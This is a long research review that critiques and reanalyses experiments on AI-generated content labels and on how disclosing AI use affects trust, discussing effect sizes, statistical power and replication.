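| Study and outcome | Label's effect on true content | Label's effect on false content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang, credibility | −5.2% | +17.8% | 23.1% |
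| Li and Yang, perceived accuracy | −0.4% | +0.2% | 0.6% |
| Li and Yang, credibility | −1.4% | −0.2% | 1.2% |
| Li and Yang, willingness to share | −3.1% | +1.7% | 4.8% |

The published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3% to 4% for Li and Yang's difference in perceived accuracy. Their data therefore rule out a difference close to 23% for the content and label they used.

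They did find a small reversal in willingness to share (p = 0.008). But twelve of their tests involved the label, and if those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 9% of the time. The effect on sharing is worth testing again.

Lin and Zhang suggest that favourable attitudes to AI in China might explain why their result differs from Western ones. Li and Yang's participants were also Chinese, and came from the same panel in the same spring, so national attitudes can't explain why these two studies disagree. Differences in design might explain it. Lin and Zhang's participants saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts, which probably made the label more noticeable, and their label was a red warning. Li and Yang didn't check whether people had noticed their label. Larger experiments have also tested labels on both true and false content, and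 in one of them Longoni and colleagues found small drops in belief in both.

Li and Yang did not randomly assign participants to see labels. They recruited the whole labelled group first and the unlabelled group afterwards. The gap was probably short, since they got ethical approval on 22 April and submitted the paper on 30 April. The text also reports 546 men and 254 women, while the table reverses those numbers.

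Their sample size calculation was also odd. They assumed a medium effect of f = 0.25, equivalent to d = 0.5 for two groups, and calculated that they needed 36 people. That number makes sense only for measuring changes within people, but comparing two separate groups at the power they wanted would take about 210. They then recruited far more than 36 to allow for the unpredictability of mobile experiments, and ended up with almost exactly the 786 needed to detect an effect of d = 0.2.

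### Three smaller studies

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment presented at AIES, a conference on AI ethics. Members of a Dutch panel each saw one headline, about either rising immigration or a donation to the national museum, with a byline naming either a human journalist or AI. The researchers recruited 286 people and analysed 207 after removing careless answers and outliers. They checked only afterwards whether the sample was large enough, again assuming f = 0.25.

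The AI byline lowered the source's credibility by about 0.37 standard deviations (p = 0.01), with no significant difference between headlines. Some effect is easy to believe because Longoni and colleagues found a larger drop in trust in AI reporters with a much bigger sample. The size of the effect in this study is less certain. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, significant results from studies with this sample size would average about 0.36. Many participants also missed or forgot the byline. Only 47 of the 106 shown the AI version correctly said that a human had not written the article.

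The political finding is weaker. Morosoli and colleagues conclude that the AI byline made people less willing to share political news but not other news, based on an interaction with p = 0.03. The byline's overall effect on sharing was close to zero, so it probably made people more willing to share the museum story by about as much as it made them less willing to share the immigration story. Each change would be around 0.3 standard deviations, which would not be significant on its own with roughly 50 people per group. With one headline per topic, the study can't separate the effect of politics from other differences between the immigration and museum stories.

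In a laboratory study published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Prajod and colleagues found that detailed disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not in political ones. They report no test of whether the two changes differed. Data Colada lists this as a common mistake, because one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish an interaction.

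The researchers calculated that they needed 36 people, again assuming an effect size of f = 0.25. They recruited 40 and analysed 34, because six said in interviews that they hadn't noticed or read a disclosure. Judging by the published percentages, 16 people saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones. Of those 18, 4 subscribed to the outlet when the articles were largely AI-written and had detailed disclosures, compared with 17 of all 34 when there was no disclosure. One more subscriber would probably have made that result non-significant. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or familiarity with the task could explain some of the change.

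The smallest groups were in *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 60 students at a high school in Henan province, China, to see no AI labels, simple ones or detailed ones. The researchers had 54 valid questionnaires, or about 18 per group. They wrote that at least 15 per group gave adequate power, but didn't say for what size of effect. Simple labels increased students' trust in a social media bot and their willingness to interact with it, but lowered their trust in news posts with AI-generated images.

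The researchers also tested whether these effects depended on how much students used the internet, and concluded that simple labels suit light users while a short explanation works better for heavy users. With 18 students per group and many outcomes, the study could detect such interactions only if they were very large. Teachers and platforms shouldn't design labels around that conclusion until a much larger study confirms it.

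### When a small sample is enough

One reasonable argument for small studies is that repeated measures, as in Lin and Zhang's within-subject design, reduce the number of people needed. If each person gives one rating with a label and one without, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 196 people to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power, compared with 786 in separate groups. Li and Yang also benefited because everyone rated both true and false content, so the standard error of their interaction was about 1.4 times that of the overall label effect rather than twice.

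This argument applies only to comparisons within the same person. The Henan students each viewed twelve items but saw only one disclosure condition, so an unusually trusting student could raise their group's average on all twelve. The same problem affects Prajod and colleagues' comparison of one-line and detailed disclosures. Asking each person to rate more articles gives a better measure of that person but doesn't make a sample of 18 people more representative.

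Eye-tracking is slow and needs special equipment, which limits how many people a team can test. Chen and colleagues argue that it records attention from moment to moment, whereas questionnaires depend on what people can consciously report. This makes it useful for testing whether people look at a label and which position draws their attention. It is less useful for measuring trust, and it gives researchers many measures to choose from. In Henan, heat maps suggested that labels drew more attention to the bot's comments, but average viewing time for the bot material fell from 1.70 seconds without a label to 1.35 with a simple label and 1.17 with a detailed one.

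Small samples are easiest to justify in interview studies. Without the interviews, Prajod and colleagues would have kept treating source-checking as a sign of distrust, however many people they tested. In the interviews, 8 of the 11 people who preferred a one-line disclosure also suggested letting readers click for more detail, a design worth testing. A sample of 40 can't show how common these views are. The six people who missed a disclosure were 15% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Still, six cases are enough to show that some people will miss a disclosure even after being told to read it.

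## Large preregistered survey experiments on labelled content

At least seven research teams ran preregistered survey experiments on AI labels between 2023 and 2025, with samples ranging from 877 to 7,579 people. Most of these experiments had a good chance of detecting an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations, so inflated results are much less of a concern than in the smaller studies.

### Headlines and articles

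Altay and Gilardi recruited 4,976 people through the opt-in panel Prolific for two experiments. In one experiment, run in August and September 2023, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts with a picture but no source. Each headline had two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half said how likely they were to share each post. In one group, every headline by ChatGPT carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

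The label lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33), compared with a group that saw no labels. In March 2024, about 3,000 Americans and Britons saw ten of the stories with a similar label, and the drop was 0.12 points (0.04 to 0.20). The researchers' main figures of 0.17 and 0.11 are slightly smaller because they combine accuracy with sharing.

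In another group, the researchers put the label on some human-written headlines. Ratings of these fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison, about as much as ratings of the AI-written headlines did. People were evidently reacting to the label rather than the writing. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

A "False" label had a much larger effect, lowering ratings by 0.56 points, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". The AI label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that AI had written only a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they explained that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the effect was about the same as with no explanation. This difference gives some support to the EU's separate icons for generated and modified content.

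In their conceptual replication with a full article, Wang and colleagues found that perceived accuracy fell by 4.1% of the scale's range, compared with 4.2% and 2.4% in the two headline experiments.

Wang and colleagues don't give a standardised effect, but their tables allow a conversion. With two groups of about equal size,

standard error ≈ 2 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

The unweighted standard error was 0.029 with 3,861 people, so the standard deviation was about 0.90. Dividing the effect by 0.90 gives d = −0.18 with survey weights and −0.22 without them.

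The researchers suggest that low-quality opt-in samples may explain some of the mixed results in earlier work. Their data can't show this, because no opt-in group read the same article. If anything, the close match with the headline experiments suggests that opt-in panels produce roughly accurate results on this question.

### Explaining AI first

Before the article, a random half of Wang and colleagues' participants read a short text about generative AI. It said that the technology can write like a person and that online news media had started using it. The researchers expected this to strengthen the label effect, but the effect shrank by two thirds. The table shows average confidence in the article's accuracy, relative to people who saw neither the explanation nor the label:

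| | No label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Explanation first | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal, so the label was less of a shock. This fits the rise in confidence in the labelled article, from −0.24 to −0.14. But confidence in the unlabelled article also fell slightly. In the unweighted data that fall was larger, at 0.12 points, and accounted for about half of the narrowing of the gap between the two articles. Some people who had just read that newsrooms use AI may have suspected that AI wrote the unlabelled article too.

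The finding is less secure than the main label effect. The difference between the two label effects was 0.160 points with a standard error of 0.070, or about 2.3 standard errors from zero. The unweighted difference was nearly four standard errors from zero. The finding deserves a replication with the interaction as the main test, especially because it bears on what will happen as people get used to AI.

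### Labels about process and labels about harm

Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels, which describe how someone made an image, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. They surveyed Americans from Lucid, another opt-in panel, in the autumn and winter of 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's claim.

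The October experiment had 3,223 participants and four labels modelled on ones platforms already used. The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Only the gap between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant.

In December, the researchers built the labels from separate parts to compare the parts more cleanly. Some of the 4,356 participants saw a statement that AI had generated the image, some saw a warning that it "could mislead people", and some saw both. The published estimates imply that the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, the warning alone by about 0.21, and the two together by 0.34, which is less than the sum of their separate effects. The advantage that harm labels had in October therefore did not reappear in this direct comparison.

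Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan also found almost no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a paper at the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media. They recruited 877 German Instagram users through Prolific in April 2025 and asked whether the events in a series of posts had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. However, the small print under both labels said that AI had generated the media, so the experiment shows only that adding a warning to an AI label made no detectable difference.

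Process labels do inform people about how content was made. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants rated the AI statement 0.65 standard deviations more helpful than the warning for understanding how the image was made. But they also rated it more helpful for judging whether the content was true. Many people will probably read the EU's label as a judgement on trustworthiness too, although its drafters didn't intend it as one.

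### Persuasion

A label that makes people doubt a message might also make it less persuasive. To test this, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans from Prolific in July 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose issues on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message, and rated their support again. The researchers told a third of participants that an expert AI model had written the message and a third that a human policy expert had. They did not tell the rest who wrote it.

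The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. This effect was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to remove more than about a fifth of a message's effect. Inattention can't explain the result, because 94.6% of people in the AI-label group believed AI had written the message.

The comparison with the human expert label is less clear. The AI label made messages 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who believed the label they saw, the gap was 1.82 points (p = 0.063). Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Age was one of five traits the researchers examined, but the result survived their correction for multiple tests. The comparison with no label matters more for labelling rules,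 since human authors will not have to label their work.

Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, which seems to conflict with the headline and article experiments. Their groups had about 530 people each, which gave them roughly an 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as Wang and colleagues' but only a 37% chance of detecting one of 0.1 standard deviations. The label's wording may also matter, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated". It may also matter that 31% of people in the group without a label already thought AI was the author.

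Wang and colleagues' experiment is thus the better evidence that a label can affect perceived accuracy without affecting persuasion, because it measured both in the same people. The label lowered their accuracy ratings but left their policy support unchanged. The researchers suggest that support for a policy reflects settled political views that one article won't shift. But in their own results, support was 0.31 points higher among participants who read a one-sided article in favour of basic income than among those who read a balanced one, so the article could change opinions. The label did not noticeably weaken this effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about half.

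One reason for the split is that a small loss of persuasiveness is easy to miss. If a label made a message seem 5% less accurate and the message then became 5% less persuasive, the shift in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment would fall from 9.74 points to about 9.25, a change far too small for them to detect. The label might therefore have a real effect on persuasion that is too small to matter much.

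The questions also differ in what people can use to answer them. People asked how accurate an article is have few clues besides the AI label, unless they know the subject, while people asked about a policy can draw on the arguments they have just read. An argument for paying student athletes is just as good if an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on evidence and logic, and that the result might differ for AI messages built on personal stories. Readers have more reason to care who wrote a message when it describes the writer's own experience.

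The same reasoning suggests that images are different. A photograph persuades people that an event took place because they assume a camera recorded it, and an AI label removes that assumption. This may be why labels did change belief in the claims behind fake images. The null result on persuasion applies to written arguments and shouldn't be extended to deepfakes.

### Sharing and signing up

Results on sharing are weaker and less consistent than results on accuracy. In Altay and Gilardi's two experiments, the label lowered willingness to share by 0.12 and 0.10 points, close to the drops in perceived accuracy, but neither result was statistically significant. The combined drop of about 0.10 points was borderline significant. Wittenberg and colleagues' "AI-Generated" label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December. Together, those two results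 are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations.

Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that AI labels reduce belief without much effect on engagement, but their results don't firmly establish that the two effects differ. All four sharing estimates are negative, so a small reduction in sharing seems at least as likely as no effect.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured a choice instead of a stated intention. They had 2,870 UK adults from Prolific read an article about protests in California, taken from *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write. The article appeared with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a credit line. The credit for the AI image read "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". Participants could then ask to receive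 the site's weekly newsletter. They learned only afterwards that they would not receive it.

Of the people who saw the unlabelled AI image, 37.0% asked for the newsletter, compared with 37.2% of those who saw the labelled one. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from roughly −5 to +5 percentage points. The shares were similar for the real photograph, at 36.5% without the credit and 39.3% with it.

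Few participants took in the label. When Adena and colleagues asked whether the image was AI-generated, 51.6% of those who saw the labelled AI image said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it unlabelled. So did 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit. Participants weren't rushing, since they spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the article page. The label changed the beliefs of only about 6% of people. Even if believing that an image is AI-generated made someone 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, the label would have reduced sign-ups by only about 0.6 points, which the experiment had almost no chance of detecting.

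Adena and colleagues also split the sample by whether people correctly identified the image's origin. The AI image lowered sign-ups by about 10 percentage points among people who identified it correctly and raised them by about as much among those who got it wrong. From this, the researchers draw the bolder conclusion that AI images help an outlet when people don't recognise them and hurt it when they do.

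This reversal is partly built into the comparison. Among people who identified their picture correctly, those shown the real photograph believed it was real and those shown the AI image believed it was AI. People who were wrong believed the opposite. Both halves of the reversal would appear if people who think a picture is AI sign up less, whichever picture they saw, and the researchers' breakdown by belief shows that they do. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. People who already distrust news sites may be quicker to call a picture fake, in which case distrust would explain both the belief and the refusal to sign up.

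A further analysis avoids most of this problem by using only the differences in belief that came from random assignment. It suggests that believing the image was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the outlet, but the result for sign-ups was too imprecise to interpret. The analysis still assumes that the label affected opinions only by changing beliefs about the image, which is doubtful because at least one participant wrote that the label made them think AI had written the whole article.

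### Effects on unlabelled content

The implied authenticity effect, in which labels on some content make people believe unlabelled content more, has a parallel in fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones slightly more. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

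Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to test for this effect. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. In the two labelled groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled posts by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This increase was about a fifth the size of the drop in belief in labelled images.

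Whether this is bad depends on which posts people believed more. Belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. The experiment was too small to show that these figures differ. If most of the rise is for real photographs, the labels are helping people to trust genuine pictures.

If a label lowers belief in a fake image by 0.091, and the presence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.019, labelling reduces total belief in fakes only if it covers more than about 17% of them. If the increase is 0.011, the lower figure, the threshold is about 11%. These rough estimates assume that the increase stays the same however many labels people see. Nobody knows whether it does, and people who rarely see a label may not draw any conclusion from its absence.

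It is also unclear how the researchers measured exposure. They define it in one place as having seen at least one label at any point, and in another as having seen one before rating a given post. Under the second definition, later posts are more likely to count as exposed. If people become more trusting as they work through the 12 posts, this could be mistaken for a small implied authenticity effect.

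Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the effect on false claims with human-made images, which is more worrying. They had registered several competing predictions. Labels might make people think harder about every post, think harder only about labelled posts, or treat a label as a sign that a claim was false. The results best fitted the last of these, over-reliance on the label, although belief in true claims with human-made images did not change detectably.

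Pawelczyk and colleagues included no false claims paired with human-made images, so they could not have seen this problem. The problem matters because an old photograph with a false caption can mislead people, and it will carry no AI label.

People relied on labels even when some were wrong. In one of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' groups, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made images wrongly had one. People in this group were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw correct labels. Participants were still suspicious of the labels. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The researchers acknowledge that this question was leading. Among everyone who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms.

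Altay and Gilardi did not find an implied authenticity effect, but their result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points when others carried labels, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The upper bound is about 2.2% of the scale's range, so the data are compatible with the 1.9% that Pawelczyk and colleagues found. The researchers had also told everyone, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled. Both groups therefore had the same reason to assume that a human wrote the unlabelled headlines, so comparing the groups could have hidden the effect.

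### Which results recur

The table gives the effect of a plain AI label in each experiment where the researchers reported it. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Study | Fieldwork and country | Accuracy or belief | Sharing, interest or sign-ups | Opinion on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | 2023, US; 2024, US and UK | −0.21 and −0.12 on a 6-point scale | −0.12 and −0.10 (n.s.) | – |
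| Wittenberg and colleagues | 2023, US | −0.14 and about −0.23 SD | −0.04 and −0.07 SD (n.s.) | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024, Britain | −0.18 SD | −0.10 on a 4-point scale | −0.02 on a 5-point scale (n.s.) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 2024, US | n.s. | n.s. | +0.1 on a 100-point scale (n.s.) |
| Adena and colleagues | 2025, UK | – | +0.2 percentage points (n.s.) | – |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 2025, Germany | −0.27 SD | – | – |

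The most dependable result is that labels slightly reduce perceived accuracy or belief. Separate teams found this with headlines, a full article and images, and in both a probability sample and opt-in panels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results are consistent with it. The exception is Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where the label called the AI an expert. Effects on sharing and engagement are less certain, and the evidence that labels don't reduce persuasion comes from two experiments about policy arguments. The implied authenticity effect appeared in two experiments with images, but it is small and its consequences depend on what people end up believing.

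The teams were more independent of one another than their samples were, because five of the seven recruited from Prolific, where people take surveys regularly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues accepted only people who had already completed more than 50 surveys, and only 2.3% of Pawelczyk and colleagues' participants were 55 or older. This makes Wang and colleagues' probability sample valuable, but none of the other teams checked their results on sharing or implied authenticity in a comparable sample.

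All the fieldwork also took place when fewer people used AI than do now. Wang and colleagues cite a survey from around the time of their experiment in which 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT and 7% used it every week, so a label naming ChatGPT must have meant little to many of their participants. There is a hint in the results of their experiment with the explanation that familiarity weakens label effects. If it does, the measured effects may overstate how people react today, but testing whether they have declined over time would take a meta-analysis. The largest drop in the table comes from 2025, but that experiment differed from the earlier ones in country, images and question. Repeating the older experiments with their original materials would separate the effect of time from the effect of design, and Gallegos and colleagues call for their own experiment to be repeated this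 way.

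## Scenario experiments on trust in people who disclose AI use

The experiments described so far mostly measured what people think of content, but others measure what people think of the person behind it, such as a professor, designer or manager who admits to using AI. An earlier finding by Longoni and colleagues gave reason to expect larger effects here, since an AI tag lowered trust in the reporter far more than belief in the headlines.

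Researchers usually test how disclosing AI use affects trust with a scenario, or vignette. Participants read a short description of somebody doing a job. In one version the person discloses that they used AI, and in the other nobody mentions AI. Participants then rate how far they would trust the person. As in the label experiments, the work is the same in both versions. But the person is fictional, and participants risk nothing by trusting them. Participants also know almost nothing else about the person, so a single sentence about AI may affect their trust more than it would if the person were a colleague of ten years.

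### Thirteen experiments by one team

Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma: how AI disclosure erodes trust*. (Morosoli and colleagues have a different paper with a similar title.) Their scenarios covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't.

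*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a news article from the researchers' own university, gives the size of three of these drops. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

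Studies 9 to 13 tested other ways the effect might disappear. It held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's even when the machine does as well, did not fully explain it. When the researchers pooled their experiments, the drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it was still there.

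Reports of the paper's total number of participants differ. Ober gives more than 5,000. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study of Amazon reviews, gives more than 3,000 and describes all 13 experiments as preregistered. Ober's figure is more likely to be right, because Ober's article quotes both researchers and Dibia mentions the experiments only in passing. That passing mention is also weak evidence that all 13 were preregistered. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's article mentions preregistration, so it is unclear which experiments were preregistered.

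### Why admitting AI use might cost trust

Schilke and Reimann argue that people who disclose AI use lose trust because they lose legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. People expect a professor to grade essays personally. A professor who admits using AI seems to depart from that norm, and therefore seems less predictable and riskier to rely on. Studies 6 to 8 tested this explanation and supported it.

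In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) split legitimacy into three perceptions: whether the conduct is typical, and whether the person is committed to the job and authentic. They preregistered an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a spinning loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46, p = 0.03).

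The estimate of 0.46 is very rough because each group had only 47 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.87. If the true effect is 0.46, an identical study would have only about a 60% chance of a significant result.

The evidence for why trust drops is weaker than the evidence that it drops. Schilke and Reimann randomly assigned the disclosure, but not the three perceptions that are supposed to explain its effect. A participant who disliked the director may have rated him lower on everything, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish which perception came first. Participants also answered 13 questions about the director's typicality, authenticity and commitment before they rated their trust in him, which may have made these concerns count for more in their trust ratings.

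Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They propose that AI help makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether the message reflects well or badly on them. An apology, for example, would be weaker evidence of warmth if AI helped write it. In two scenario studies with 399 people in total, participants saw senders of thanks and apologies as less warm when a note said AI had helped with the message, but the note did not have this effect for boasts and blame.

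The two explanations lead to different predictions about unpleasant messages. If AI help only weakens the evidence a message gives about its sender, disclosing it should do little harm to a manager who sends a harsh letter, and might even help. Schilke and Reimann's dismissal letter was harsh, and disclosure still lowered trust, which favours the legitimacy explanation. But one barely significant result isn't enough to choose between the two. Khadpe and colleagues' results don't resolve this either, because they measured warmth instead of trust, and a manager who uses ChatGPT can seem careless without seeming colder.

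### What repetition by one team can show

Thirteen consistent results make it very unlikely that the whole finding is a fluke. The scenarios ranged from grading to advertising, so the effect can't depend on one badly worded scenario.

Schilke told Ober that trust fell significantly in all 13 experiments, which would happen only about 5% of the time if each had 80% power. The two reported totals work out to an average of roughly 230 or 385 people per experiment. If each experiment split that many people into two equal groups, it would have had at least a 96% chance of success with a true effect of 0.5. The chance would have been 50% at best if the true effect was 0.2, and a perfect record would then strongly suggest that some failures went unreported. The run of successes is therefore believable if the effect is fairly large, as the effect on trust in AI reporters was. A complete set of preregistrations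 would also help, because outsiders could look for experiments that the team had planned but not published.

When a team repeats its own experiments, the repetition can't reveal mistakes that the team makes every time. The same people write the scenarios, choose the trust questions and decide whom to exclude. If they word a disclosure so that it sounds like a confession, they may do so in all 13 experiments. Recruiting from the same panel also carries any peculiarity of its members from one experiment to the next.

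In their follow-up paper, Schilke and Reimann added a supplementary replication of the dismissal-letter experiment, not of any of the original 13, and found the same pattern. The replication kept the same design but added questions about the director's ability, benevolence and integrity. If people object to AI mainly when somebody is losing a job, trust would drop in both experiments, and neither could show that the drop was specific to dismissals.

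### Tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of any of the 13 experiments. Several teams have tested similar claims with their own materials, and the closest test comes from Macquarie University in Australia.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, as a work email or a social media post. Afterwards, they told participants that JT had written it without AI, that JT had used AI to refine their thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. Participants then rated JT on a seven-point scale for traits such as honesty and reliability. The researchers preregistered the study and analysed 547 of the 642 people who completed it.

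Their published averages allow a comparison with Schilke and Reimann's results. Ober's article gives no standardised effects for the first three cases:

| Study and case | Drop in average trust | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann (2025), professor's grading | 16% | – |
| Schilke and Reimann (2025), firm's advertisements | 18% | – |
| Schilke and Reimann (2025), graphic designer | 20% | – |
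| Schilke and Reimann (2026), dismissal letter | 15% | 0.46 |
| Sahebi and colleagues, AI-assisted post | 14% | 0.68 |
| Sahebi and colleagues, AI-assisted email | 3% | 0.16 |
| Sahebi and colleagues, post written by AI alone | 26% | 1.08 |
| Sahebi and colleagues, email written by AI alone | 26% | 1.11 |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how researchers number the scale. On a scale that starts at 1, a fall from 5 to 4 is 20%. If the scale started at 0, the same fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

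The Macquarie study supports the claim that people trust someone less when they know AI was involved, but using AI to polish a work email had no statistically significant effect on trust. The 95% confidence interval for the email runs from a gain of about 0.13 points to a loss of about 0.43, whereas a 16% loss would have been almost 0.9 points. Trust fell more for the social media post than for the email, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people look for personal expression on social media but see AI as a productivity tool at work. The study used only one text for each setting, so the difference could also come from the wording.

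This finding is hard to reconcile with a trust penalty that persists no matter how people soften the disclosure. One possible reason is that readers care less about an email on remote work than about a grade or an investment.

Besides using new materials, the study differs from a direct replication in two ways. First, the comparison group was told that JT had used no AI, whereas Schilke and Reimann's dismissal-letter experiment compared disclosure with silence. That assurance should widen the gap between the groups, which makes the small effect for the email more notable. Second, the researchers revealed how JT had written the message. JT neither disclosed nor hid it, so the study measures reactions to AI use more than to disclosure.

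Sahebi and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't correctly say who had written the message. This removed 4.1% of those told about a human author, 18.4% of those told about AI assistance and 22.3% of those told about AI alone. Removing people after they have seen different versions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. However, the main results were the same when the researchers analysed all 642 people, so the uneven exclusions probably don't explain the penalty.

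Participants seemed unaware of their own reaction to disclosure. They rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7, and predicted that a disclosure would barely change their view of a text (4.17, where 4 meant no change). Surveys that ask people how they would respond to a disclosure are therefore a poor substitute for experiments.

In a larger set of studies from Duke University, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. They found that people who use AI at work expect, and receive, lower ratings of their competence and motivation. According to an earlier poster by the same team, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), they compared AI users with employees who got help from other sources, which separates the effect of AI from the effect of needing help. The poster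 also describes a hiring task with real incentives, in which people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

Results in advertising are less uniform. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites research by Koning and Voorveld in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. This is a reason to be cautious about the 18% drop among investors who saw a firm's advertisements. Overall, independent teams have confirmed that people often judge AI users more harshly, but not that disclosure lowers trust in every setting or by a consistent amount.

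### Disclosure compared with being found out

Participants who read nothing about AI will mostly assume that a human did the work. Their ratings therefore show how AI users fare in the best case for staying silent, when nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when somebody else reveals the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Trust then fell further than after voluntary or mandatory disclosure.

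Someone deciding whether to disclose has to weigh a certain loss against a possible larger one. If trust is all that matters to them, silence stops paying when

chance of being found out > trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost by exposure

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 0.5 points and being exposed lowers it by 0.8. Staying silent then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 63%. The finding that exposure is worse therefore isn't enough to show that disclosing is the better choice, because that also depends on how much worse exposure is and how likely it is.

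People can't reliably detect AI writing from the text alone. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, which is about chance. But AI use can be discovered in other ways. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% of reviewers suspected AI authorship, rising to 35.1% for books about generative AI. Some pointed to leftover ChatGPT responses or authors who didn't seem to exist. The chance of exposure can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many AI-written books went unnoticed or how many accusations were wrong.

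Not disclosing AI use may also bring a benefit that scenario experiments miss because they keep the work the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20p for each of four political paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the paragraph's writer. Readers knew that the writer would receive triple the amount sent and could return some of it, so sending more indicated trust. They didn't know which writers had used AI, but on average they sent those writers 1.56p more than the others. The experiment had no group that knew about the AI use, so it can't show whether disclosure would have cancelled the advantage.

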